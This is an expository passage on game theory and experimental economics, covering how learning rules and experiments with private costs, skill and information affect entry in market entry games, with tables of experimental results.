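where S is the expected number of other entrants. The term r(c − 1 − S) is his expected gain from entering. Apart from the factor 1/Q, this is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology, in which a strategy spreads in proportion to its advantage.

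For hypothetical reinforcement, the expected change after round n is approximately

β/(n + 1) · y(1 − y) · [r(c − 1 − S) − (1/β) log(y/(1 − y))].

The extra term comes from the randomness in the player's choices, and it pulls his probability towards 50%. The term matters less when β is large.

Learning slows with experience under both rules, but it is much slower here under reinforcement. Each round adds about $8 to Q whatever the player does, so Q is about 8n after n rounds. A given expected gain therefore moves a player about 8β times as far under hypothetical reinforcement as under reinforcement.

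### Why mixed equilibria are saddle points

In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, every player enters with probability 0.22 and expects no gain from entering, so under the replicator equation neither the total of the entry probabilities nor the differences between them change on average. But two kinds of disturbance affect the equilibrium differently.

If all six players enter with probability 0.23, each faces on average 0.05 more opponents than in equilibrium and becomes less likely to enter, so total entry falls back to its equilibrium level.

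Suppose A enters with probability 0.23, B with 0.21 and the other four players with 0.22. Expected total entry is unchanged, but A faces 0.01 fewer expected opponents than in equilibrium and B faces 0.01 more. A becomes more likely to enter and B less likely, so the difference between them grows. If all six players instead erred by the same amount in the same direction, that error would shrink five times as fast as this difference grows.

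A saddle point is an equilibrium that attracts play along some directions and repels it along others. If every player starts by entering half the time, too many enter, so the group first moves towards the symmetric equilibrium. Small differences between the players then carry the group away from it.

The same happens among the players who randomise in an asymmetric mixed equilibrium. Unless the capacity is a whole number, there are at least two such players, because a player who randomised alone would know how many others enter and so would not be indifferent. But in a pure equilibrium every player strictly prefers his current action, so small disturbances die out.

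Leaving the saddle point can take a very long time. Near the symmetric equilibrium, the expected motion under reinforcement increases a small difference between two players by only about 10% between rounds 10 and 100, compared with almost sevenfold under hypothetical reinforcement with β = 5. Duffy and Hopkins's simulations of various learning models nevertheless showed a pronounced movement towards equilibrium within 100 rounds. Chance events in the first few rounds probably help, since a single payoff can change a player's behaviour a lot while his propensities are small.

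### The two convergence results

Duffy and Hopkins prove that when capacity is not a whole number, reinforcement learning converges to a pure equilibrium with probability one. They also prove that hypothetical reinforcement converges with probability one to a slightly noisy version of a pure equilibrium if β is large enough. In such an outcome of the six-player game with β = 5, two players each enter about 89% of the time and the other four almost never enter.

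The proof for reinforcement has two steps. First, the expected value of Rosenthal's potential, which rises whenever a player makes a profitable switch, also rises along the expected motion, so play can't cycle forever and has to approach a point where the expected motion stops. Second, the randomness in actual play rules out the saddle points, because it keeps pushing the group off the few paths that lead into them. For hypothetical reinforcement, Duffy and Hopkins add a noise term to the potential and use the same argument.

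The proof requires a finite number of equilibria, so it doesn't cover whole-number capacities, which allow a continuum of equilibria. The theorems also describe only what happens as the number of rounds goes to infinity, and they assume that players weight all past rounds equally, although people often give more weight to recent ones.

The symmetric resting point becomes a saddle point only when β exceeds about 2.6, the value at which the slope of a player's noisy best reply passes one. This is the same slope condition as for asymmetric equilibria. With β = 1, as in the worked example, the only resting point is for all six players to enter 30% of the time, so the separation after two rounds would eventually disappear.

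### Twenty rounds with twelve players

Erev and Amnon Rapoport studied learning in groups of 12 in *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game* (1998). They kept the capacity constant throughout each 20-round session and varied what the players knew. Even when players did not know the payoff rule and saw only their own payoffs, total entry came close to equilibrium after about five rounds, as predicted by a simple reinforcement model. Total entry converged faster when players had more information.

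Over the session, individual behaviour moved closer to the symmetric mixed equilibrium. Players also switched less often between entering and staying out, which suggests that they were settling into fixed roles. Both findings are consistent with Duffy and Hopkins's point that a group near a saddle point can approach the mixed equilibrium before leaving it for a pure one. Twenty rounds were probably too few to see the move to a pure equilibrium.

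In the 100-round sessions of *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, a version of Roth and Erev's model could account for how play changed over time. But the capacity was not constant, so longer sessions alone would not have settled the question.

### One hundred rounds with six players

Duffy and Hopkins therefore kept the game the same for 100 rounds. In each session, six University of Pittsburgh undergraduates played the game from the worked example. After every 25 rounds, the experimenters drew one of those rounds at random and paid the students what they had earned in it. They ran nine sessions, three for each of three information conditions.

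- With limited information, students chose between X and Y and saw only their own payoff. They did not know that other people were involved.
- With aggregate information, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many players had entered in each round.
- With full information, they also saw what each of the other five had chosen, listed by ID number, for the last ten rounds.

The table shows how many of the last ten rounds each player entered, sorted from most to least within each group. In a pure equilibrium, a group's list would be 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0.

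| Group | Rounds entered out of the last ten | Average number of entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Limited 1 | 6, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.1 |
| Limited 2 | 10, 8, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.9 |
| Limited 3 | 10, 8, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
| Aggregate 1 | 7, 7, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 2.1 |
| Aggregate 2 | 10, 10, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2.3 |
| Aggregate 3 | 10, 9, 6, 5, 0, 0 | 3.0 |
| Full 1 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| Full 2 | 10, 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
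| Full 3 | 10, 7, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 2.0 |

Two of the three groups with full information ended in a pure equilibrium, one for the last 46 rounds and the other for the last 15. The third group stayed in one for only seven rounds, from 63 to 69. In round 70, one of the two entrants stayed out and another player entered, so the number of entrants was still two.

The other six groups also moved toward a pure equilibrium but had not reached one by round 100. In all three conditions, play was at first much further from a pure equilibrium than from the mixed ones, but by the last ten rounds it was closest to a pure one. This change came between rounds 50 and 60 with full information and later in the other two conditions.

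Knowing the payoff rule and the number of entrants helped students little. Their groups looked much like those with limited information and were, if anything, less sorted at the end. In the third aggregate group, an average of three players entered per round in the last ten rounds, and average earnings fell to $6.70 per player per round, below the $8 from never entering.

### What neither rule explains

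Reinforcement learning uses only a player's own payoffs, so it predicts the same behaviour in all three conditions. Hypothetical reinforcement uses the payoff rule and the number of entrants but not their identities, so it predicts no difference between the aggregate and full conditions, where students knew both the rule and the number.

Keeping a separate record of each opponent would not change this. Because payoffs are linear, a player's expected gain depends only on the expected number of other entrants. Adding up the opponents' past entry rates gives the same estimate as averaging the number of other entrants across past rounds.

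Duffy and Hopkins tested whether the payoffs a student had received from entering or those he had forgone by staying out better predicted his next choice. When students had limited information, received payoffs were the better predictor. In the other two conditions, forgone payoffs predicted entry, and received payoffs added almost nothing. Students thus seem to have adapted how they learned to the information they had.

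ID numbers may have this effect because they reveal patterns in who enters. A student who sees only "two entered" every round can't tell whether the same two people entered each time. If he sees that players 3 and 6 have entered ten times in a row, he can be fairly sure they will enter again.

ID numbers also allow a player to build a reputation by entering until the others give up. In the first full-information group, players 1, 3 and 6 competed for the two places and earned an average of only $6.20 each between rounds 31 and 40, before player 1 eventually gave in. The contest made little financial sense, since each player earns $1.80 less than by staying out when three enter, and only $0.20 more when two enter. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of such a contest. They also found no group whose members took turns as the only entrant, which would have raised everyone's average gain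 over staying out from about 7 cents to 37 cents a round.

The evidence that ID numbers matter comes from only a few groups. Rounds within a session aren't independent, so there are three observations per condition, not 300. Two groups finished in a pure equilibrium, and both had full information, which would happen by chance one time in 12 if information had no effect. Duffy and Hopkins also found that in the last ten rounds, entry was divided more unequally within all three full-information groups than within any of the three aggregate-information groups, which would happen by chance one time in 20. The difference from the limited-information groups is less clear, because one of those had the most unequal entry of all nine. The evidence that groups move towards sorting is stronger, because this happened in every condition.

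### A competition to predict play

Models that fit one experiment often predict the next one badly. In 2010, Erev and other researchers therefore published the results of one set of entry experiments and invited others to predict the results of a second set. According to *Results of Games 1st choice prediction competition* (2010), 22 teams made 25 submissions.

Each set consisted of 40 games, and groups of four played each game for 50 rounds. If E players entered, each entrant earned 10 − kE plus the outcome of a gamble with an average of zero. The safer option paid zero on average. With k = 4, for example, two players enter in a pure equilibrium, and each of the four enters half the time in the symmetric one. The players did not know the payoff rule, but after each round they saw what they had earned and what the other choice would have paid.

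The organisers scored models on how well they predicted entry, average earnings and the rate at which players switched actions. They divided each squared error by the sampling variance in the data, so a model with exactly the right probabilities would score about 1. The published games gave these scores:

| Model | Error score |
|---|---|
| Pure equilibrium | 36.7 |
| Symmetric equilibrium | 22.5 |
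| Reinforcement learning | 11.1 |
| Stochastic fictitious play | 7.6 |
| Small samples and inertia | 1.5 |

The organisers fitted the learning models' parameters to data, which gave them an advantage over the equilibria, which have no parameters to fit. The symmetric equilibrium predicted behaviour better than the pure equilibria did, but it was still far from accurate. In games where it predicts entry half the time, players choosing independently each round would switch in 50% of rounds. They actually switched in 17% to 38% of rounds, so they had neither settled into fixed roles, as in a pure equilibrium, nor randomised independently each round.

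In the last model in the table, a player sometimes explores at random and sometimes repeats his last choice, especially if recent results have not surprised him. Otherwise he compares the two actions using their overall average payoffs and a sample of one to three past rounds. Relying on such small samples can make him overlook rare large losses or gains.

Wei Chen, Chih-Han Chen, Yi-Shan Lee and Shu-Yu Liu of National Taiwan University won the competition by changing one assumption. In *Bounded Memory, Inertia, Sampling and Weighting Model for Market Entry Games*, they let players draw their small samples only from the last six rounds, while still remembering the overall average. On the new games their model scored 1.02, against 1.17 for the version with unlimited memory. It also predicted better when they fitted the model to the second set of games and predicted the first.

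These results favour inertia and short memories over the two classic rules as a description of the first 50 rounds. They don't test sorting over longer periods, and the gambles made it harder for players to learn which action was better. The competition scored models only on averages for each game, so a model could do well without predicting which individuals would enter.

### Learning as a differential equation

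The theorems of Duffy and Hopkins describe where learning ends, but not how long it takes. Bou Dagher, Perepelitsa and Zatorska (2026), in *On a PDE model for Learning in Stochastic Market Entry Games*, study the duration by following the distribution of propensities across a large group instead of each player's propensities.

They simplify the game by setting the payoff from staying out to zero, so only the propensity to enter, x, ever changes. A player with propensity x enters with probability p(x), which rises with x. Let f(x, t) be the density of players with propensity x at time t, and let τ be the time between rounds. In the notation of the linear entry game, their equation is

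∂f/∂t = −[r(N − 1)/τ] · a · ∂(pf)/∂x + [r²(N − 1)²/(2τ)] · [a² + b/(N − 1)] · ∂²(pf)/∂x².

Here a = (c − 1)/(N − 1) − p̄ and b = p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average entry probability in the group and (c − 1)/(N − 1) is the symmetric equilibrium probability.

The first term on the right is a drift. When players enter too rarely on average, a is positive and propensities rise, and they fall when players enter too often. The second term is diffusion, which spreads propensities out because payoffs vary randomly from round to round. When average entry reaches the symmetric equilibrium level, a is zero and the drift stops, but the diffusion continues and pushes players towards very high or very low propensities.

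Totals settle before roles do because the drift is much faster than the diffusion that remains once a is zero. The drift has a rate of r(N − 1)/τ, while the diffusion has a rate of about r²(N − 1)/(2τ). The model assumes that r is small, so each round changes propensities only slightly.

Bou Dagher and colleagues define sorting as the share of players with propensities in any bounded range going to zero, and they prove that this happens in their equation. They also prove that average entry ends up close to the symmetric equilibrium level if learning steps are small enough and every player always has at least some minimum chance of entering.

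Their equation explains sorting differently from the saddle-point argument. In it, players' propensities are independent, so everyone faces the same average crowd, the drift moves all propensities in the same direction, and only chance separates the players. In a small group, the drift also separates them, because frequent entrants face fewer opponents. Independence is plausible when there are many players, but Bou Dagher and colleagues assume it rather than derive it from the learning rule. They also assume that the capacity is a whole number, the case the earlier theorems leave out.

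### When learning leads to the symmetric equilibrium

When people play an entry game only once or a few times, the symmetric equilibrium predicts total entry reasonably well but describes individuals poorly. Learning moves a group towards the right total before players settle into roles, which may take more than twenty rounds.

When a fixed group plays the same game many times without private costs, the symmetric equilibrium is the wrong long-run prediction, because learning leads identical players to behave differently. It also predicts slightly too few entrants. In the Pittsburgh sessions it predicts 1.32, while the groups averaged between 1.65 and 2.39 over all 100 rounds. Eight of the nine averages were closer to 2, the number of entrants in a pure equilibrium, than to 1.32.

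Private differences in payoffs can reverse this conclusion. The noise in hypothetical reinforcement has the same effect as giving each player a new private gain or loss from entering in every round, drawn from a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with slightly fatter tails than the normal. In the six-player game, if the standard deviation of these private amounts is above about 91 cents (β below 2), the best replies are flatter than slope one everywhere. The symmetric outcome is then the only resting point, and learning leads to it. If the standard deviation is below about 70 cents (β above 2.6), the symmetric outcome is a saddle point and the group eventually leaves it.

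## Experiments with private costs, skills and signals

In most entry experiments, the players have identical payoffs, so the theory can't predict which of them will enter. If the experimenter gives each player a private cost or value, the symmetric cutoff predicts who will enter. By changing these costs or values every round, the experimenter can also estimate each player's cutoff, then check whether players use cutoffs at all, whether the cutoffs match the theory, and whether they change with experience.

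### Running for office

Großer and Palfrey (2016), in *Candidate entry and political polarization*, ran such an experiment with 148 students at Florida State University. In groups of 4 or 10, each student privately learned their favourite policy, a number between 1 and 100, and then decided whether to run for office, which cost 10 or 20 points. The group elected one of the candidates, whose favourite policy took effect. Everyone lost a point for each unit between that policy and their own favourite, and the winner received 5 points. If nobody ran, the computer picked a winner at random.

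Because voters knew nothing about the candidates' views, in equilibrium candidates vote for themselves, the others vote at random, and all candidates are equally likely to win. People with extreme views have the most reason to run, because a random policy would on average be about 50 units away from someone whose favourite was 1, compared with 25 units for someone whose favourite was 50.

The symmetric equilibrium therefore has two cutoffs, equally far from the centre. For example, in a group of four with a cost of 10, students should run if their favourite policy is at most 42 or at least 59. In half the sessions, voters also learned whether each party's nominee came from the left or right half of the range, which should reduce entry.

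| Group size | Cost of running | Parties | Equilibrium entry | Observed entry | Entry with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | No | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 4 | 10 | Yes | 67% | 67% | 57% |
| 4 | 20 | No | 42% | 56% | 46% |
| 4 | 20 | Yes | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| 10 | 10 | No | 43% | 52% | 47% |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | 26% | 45% | 42% |
| 10 | 20 | No | 18% | 43% | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | Yes | 15% | 32% | 30% |

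The equilibrium in the table is the only symmetric one in six of the eight treatments. The other two, with parties and the lower cost, have another symmetric equilibrium with two pairs of cutoffs.

In all twelve comparisons that changed only one of the group size, the cost and the parties, entry moved in the predicted direction. But the level of entry was often different from the prediction. Too many students ran where the theory predicts few candidates, and too few ran where it predicts the most.

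To find out whether students used cutoffs, Großer and Palfrey looked for the pair of cutoffs that misclassified the fewest of each student's decisions. For half of the students, the best pair misclassified at most 20%. Someone who tossed a coin in each of the 30 rounds at a given cost would score about 37% on average, because the best-fitting cutoffs also pick up chance patterns. Most students therefore followed cutoffs loosely. (A low error rate can also mean that a student ignored his own views. Six students ran in every round, which fits a cutoff perfectly.)

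Großer and Palfrey show the distribution of cutoffs for the treatments with the highest and lowest predicted entry. In the treatment with the lowest, the median left cutoff was close to the predicted 8. In the treatment with the highest, it was somewhat nearer the centre than the predicted 42, so the typical student was slightly more willing to run than predicted. Individual cutoffs varied widely in both.

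Mistakes can move total entry away from the equilibrium rate even when the typical cutoff is about right. If all students used the equilibrium cutoffs but did the opposite of what they prescribe 20% of the time, 29% would run when the equilibrium rate is 15%, because many more people can run by mistake than can stay out by mistake. When the equilibrium rate is 84%, 71% would run. The observed rates were 32% and 69%.

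Experience had little effect on entry, which was about the same in the first and last 15 rounds at each cost. The mistakes also raised the groups' average payoffs above the equilibrium prediction in every treatment, because moderates sometimes ran and won, and their policies suited more people.

### Why noisy choices pull entry towards one half

Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to describe players who make such mistakes. Players choose the better action more often than the worse one, and do so more reliably when the difference in expected payoffs is larger. Their expectations correctly account for the noise in everyone else's choices. The usual version uses the same formula for the probability of entering as the exploration model in the Spanish experiment, with λ measuring how strongly players respond to profit. As λ grows, their choices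 approach exact best replies.

Goeree and Holt used this idea to explain why entry is above the equilibrium level in some games and below it in others. Take the entry game without private costs, and suppose the symmetric equilibrium entry probability p* is below one half. If noisy players entered half the time or more, the market would be more crowded than in equilibrium and they would earn less by entering than by staying out, so they would enter less than half the time. Their entry probability must therefore be below one half. Noisy players enter less than half the time only when entering earns less than staying out, so their entry probability must also be above p*. When p* is above one half, the same argument shows that noise lowers entry.

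Private costs don't change this pattern in the six-player game with costs between $0 and $1. Let λ be 1, so that a player who expects to gain $1 by entering does so 73% of the time. Players then enter 27% of the time instead of 20% when the capacity is 2.1, and 69% instead of 75% when it is 5.1.

Crowding limits the effect of the noise. At the lower capacity, a single noisy player would enter 43% of the time if the other five followed the equilibrium. When all six are noisy, the entry rate is only 27%, because the extra entrants make the market less attractive.

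The last column of the table above comes from a quantal response equilibrium in which Großer and Palfrey used the same λ for all eight treatments. They estimated λ at 0.083 per point, which means that a student who expects to gain 10 points by running does so 70% of the time. This model is closer to the data than the exact equilibrium in all but one treatment, but observed entry was higher than it predicts in every treatment. In two treatments where equilibrium entry is below one half, observed entry was above one half. A pull towards one half can't explain this, so the students seem to have had some additional reason to run.

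Noise also helps explain the results from the groups in which Seale and Olson charged players different entry fees. Each group of 20 had four players at each fee from 1 to 5, and everyone knew this distribution. In the most efficient equilibrium, players with lower fees enter first.

| Entry fee | Equilibrium entry | Observed entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 46% |
| 2 | 60–65% | 66% |
| 3 | 40% | 45% |
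| 4 | 15–20% | 29% |
| 5 | 0% | 26% |

(The predicted totals in the paper cover two groups for the lowest fee but only one for fees 2 to 4. The percentages here correct for this.)

Players with the lowest fee entered too rarely and those with the highest fees too often. Noise can't explain why players with a fee of 1 entered less often than those with a fee of 2. Only eight players had each fee, so that gap may reflect individual differences.

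### Confidence in one's own skill

Many new firms fail soon after they open, and one explanation is that their founders overestimate their own ability. Camerer and Lovallo (1999) tested this in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* with a game in which entrants' payoffs depended on their rank. With a capacity of c, the top c entrants shared $50, with more for higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. Ranks were random in some rounds and in others depended on scores in a test of skill or knowledge, which players took only after making all their entry decisions.

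When ranks are random, entrants as a group break even if there are c + 5 of them, so about seven players should enter when the capacity is two. Far fewer should enter if players know their own skill. Suppose there are 12 players, the two places pay $33 and $17, and each player knows exactly what share of people he can beat. In the only symmetric equilibrium, players in roughly the top 20% enter, which gives an average of 2.4 entrants. The cutoff is this high because a player at the cutoff knows that every other entrant is better than he is, so he makes money only if at most one other player enters.

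Real players know their own skill only roughly, so the prediction for them lies somewhere between 2.4 and seven. Camerer and Lovallo found more entry when ranks depended on skill than when they were random, the opposite of what this reasoning suggests. The difference was larger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter. These volunteers apparently forgot that their competitors had also volunteered because they thought they were good, a mistake Camerer and Lovallo called reference group neglect.

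This experiment can't show whether players used a cutoff, because nobody observed how skilled each player thought he was. It also can't show which kind of confidence matters. A player may overestimate how well he will do (absolute confidence) or how well he will do compared with others (relative confidence). In equilibrium only relative skill should matter, since a high score is worth nothing if everyone else scores higher.

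In *Market entry decisions*, Bolger, Pulford and Colman (2008) manipulated and measured the confidence of 96 people, who then played 24 rounds of an entry game. In half of the rounds, payoffs depended partly on skill. They concluded that absolute confidence rather than comparison with others drove excess entry. Later research based on two experiments and archival data reached the opposite conclusion.

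These findings may be easier to reconcile if people pay too little attention to their rivals. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied founders, professionals who had considered starting a firm but hadn't, and participants in an entry experiment. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition. Someone who does this will enter when a task is easy, forgetting that it is easy for everyone else too. Several experiments have found this pattern, with too much entry into easy markets and less into difficult ones.

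Grieco and Hogarth explain extra entry without overconfidence. They argue that people like bets with unknown odds when the outcome depends on their own competence, and their experiment supports this. Ranking players by skill instead of at random makes the odds unknown and also lets players overrate themselves, so extra entry alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Chwolka and Raith (2022), in *Overconfidence as a driver of entrepreneurial market entry decisions*, call the past evidence inconclusive and argue that overconfidence has an ambiguous effect on entry, if any.

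### When nobody knows the capacity

Uncertainty about the market itself has had less effect. In the linear entry game, uncertainty around the average capacity shouldn't change the decision of a player who cares only about his expected payoff. Seale and Olson tested this with two groups of 20. In one, the capacity could be any of three consecutive numbers, and in the other, any of five. Each group entered 948 times over 100 rounds, compared with 973 to 984 times in three groups that knew the capacity.

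Brandts and Yao (2010), in *Ambiguous Information and Market Entry*, had groups of seven players choose between staying out and entering one of two markets. Each market had a capacity of 1.1 or 3.1 with equal chance, but the players knew the odds for only one of them. If they treated the unknown odds as even, an average of 1.28 players would enter each market in the symmetric equilibrium. Over 50 rounds, an average of 1.83 players entered the market with known odds and 2.13 entered the one with unknown odds.

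Noise can explain why both figures are too high, since seven players choosing at random among three options would put an average of 2.33 in each market, but it can't explain the difference between the markets. That difference shrank with experience but didn't disappear. It was absent when groups faced only one market, with either known or unknown odds, and when individuals chose between two similar lotteries without competitors. Brandts and Yao suggest that people decide less carefully in the two-market game because it is more complex.

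All players in these experiments had the same information, but in one treatment of *Entry and exit decisions under public and private information* (Chernulich, Horowitz and colleagues, 2021), only players in the market could see its payoff. In the other treatment, everyone always saw it. The market payoff fluctuated around 100 points, staying out always earned 92, and players could switch every half second.

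A player who cares only about his next payoff should enter slightly less often when he can't see the market from outside, because he may not notice that it has recovered. The 83 participants instead entered more often, apparently to find out the current payoff. But no player's payoff depended on how many others entered. In a real entry game, someone who entered out of curiosity would also lower the payoffs of everyone already there.

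### Volunteering at a private cost

In an experiment at Loyola Marymount University, 144 students played the volunteer's dilemma, in which everyone in a group received $1 if at least one member volunteered. Volunteering cost $0.20 or $0.60, and the costs changed every round. Some students knew the costs in their group, while others knew only their own. With two possible costs, a cutoff strategy means volunteering at the low cost and not at the high one, possibly randomising at one of them.

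| What a student knew | Two players: predicted | Two players: observed | Six players: predicted | Six players: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's cost is low | 80% | 51% | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone's cost is high | 40% | 37% | 10% | 21% |
| Own cost is low, some others' are high | 100% | 92% | 55% | 53% |
| Own cost is high, some others' are low | 0% | 16% | 0% | 7% |
| Only that own cost is low | 100% | 78% | 42% | 60% |
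| Only that own cost is high | 0% | 36% | 0% | 11% |

The predictions for groups with different known costs come from equilibria in which only low-cost players volunteer. With private costs, students volunteered much more often at the low cost than at the high one, but they didn't follow the cutoff exactly. In groups of two, both rates were closer to one half than predicted, as we would expect if choices were noisy.

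The experimenters predicted a rate of 55% for low-cost players in groups of six with private costs, treating the players' costs as independent. Under the rules, though, the six players either all had the same cost or were split three and three. A low-cost player was therefore equally likely to face five other low-cost players or only two. If each low-cost player volunteers with probability p and high-cost players never do, he is indifferent when

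[(1 − p)⁵ + (1 − p)²]/2 = 0.2,

which gives p = 0.42. The students volunteered more often than either figure.

The larger groups did better than predicted because some high-cost students volunteered too. Nobody volunteered about 19% of the time, compared with 36% in equilibrium. In a quarter of these groups everyone had a high cost, and in equilibrium nobody in such a group volunteers.

Hiding the costs raised the average rate of volunteering from 37.5% to 46.5%, but the students earned less because more of them volunteered unnecessarily. A student who received the benefit without volunteering was about 7% less likely to volunteer in the next round.

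### When more than one contributor is needed

Private costs are rarer still in experiments that require more than one contributor but not the whole group. Bolle and Spiller (2016), in *Not efficient but payoff dominant*, reviewed such experiments. Players knew each other's monetary payoffs in all of them except one by Palfrey and Rosenthal (1991).

*Testing game-theoretic models of free riding* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1990) is mainly about biased probabilities and learning. A selfish player's cutoff should equal the benefit multiplied by his chance of being pivotal, so a cutoff in the wrong place can mean that he has misjudged that chance.

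Suppose three players have independent costs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and everyone receives a benefit of 1 if at least two contribute. If the others each contribute with probability p, a player is pivotal with probability 2p(1 − p) and should contribute when his cost is below that. In a symmetric equilibrium this cutoff equals p, so it is either 0.5 or 0, where nobody contributes. A player who thinks the others each contribute 70% or 30% of the time should use a cutoff of 0.42. Misjudging their common contribution rate in either direction therefore lowers his cutoff from 0.5. If his cutoff is above 0.5, he must be overestimating his chance of being pivotal in some other way, or like contributing.

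In groups of four with known costs, Bolle and Spiller found that students who had been pivotal in one round were more likely to contribute in the next, although they were then playing with different people. They seem to have expected to be pivotal again, which is one way such misjudgements may arise.

Players don't need to judge probabilities if each contribution has the same value whatever the others do. A selfish player should then contribute whenever his share of the benefit exceeds his cost. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1993), in *Anomalous Behavior in Linear Public Goods Experiments*, gave people random values in such a game and changed the values after every decision. They saw much more free riding than experimenters had found when players had similar values, and very little decline in contributions over time. When a selfish player should never contribute, as in many earlier experiments, every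 mistake is a contribution and can look like generosity. Changing the values lets researchers see mistakes in both directions.

Players may also judge their chance of being pivotal better if they can talk first. In theory, even a simple "yes" or "no" can help. In the three-player example, suppose each player says "yes" if his cost is below about 0.61. If exactly two say "yes", both contribute. If all three say "yes", each contributes if his cost is below about 0.42. If fewer than two say "yes", nobody contributes. This is an equilibrium, and it raises the chance of success from 50% to 61%.

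*How Cheap Talk Enhances Efficiency in Threshold Public Goods Games* (Palfrey, Rosenthal and Roy, 2017) tested three kinds of communication in groups of three with private costs, where two contributions were needed. Players could send a yes-or-no message, send a number, or chat freely. Only free chat produced significant gains, and these were close to the theoretical maximum. So players who could send useful messages didn't necessarily find an equilibrium that used them.

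### Correlated signals

Very few experiments vary the correlation between players' signals in a game of strategic substitutes, and none of those above varies it alone. There appears to be no published test of the prediction that more similar signals eliminate symmetric pure equilibria. The Loyola Marymount experiment comes closest, since costs were correlated in groups of six but not in groups of two. But because group size also changed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of correlation.

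Other experiments show that people struggle to draw the necessary inferences. In *Cursed Beliefs with Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox studied a public good whose exact value was unknown and which only contributors could use, so players had no reason to free ride. Each player had private information about the value. The good was more likely to be provided when other players' information was favorable, so its provision was a sign of higher value. Players who overlook this contribute too little, and contributions in the experiment fell short of equilibrium.

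In an entry game, the same mistake would produce too much entry after good signals. In the earlier H/L example, where the signals agree 80% of the time, firms should enter 67% of the time after H and 33% after L. A firm that thinks its rival enters half the time, whatever its own signal, would always enter after H and never after L. If both firms reasoned this way, each would expect to gain 0.2 from entering after H but would lose 0.4 on average.
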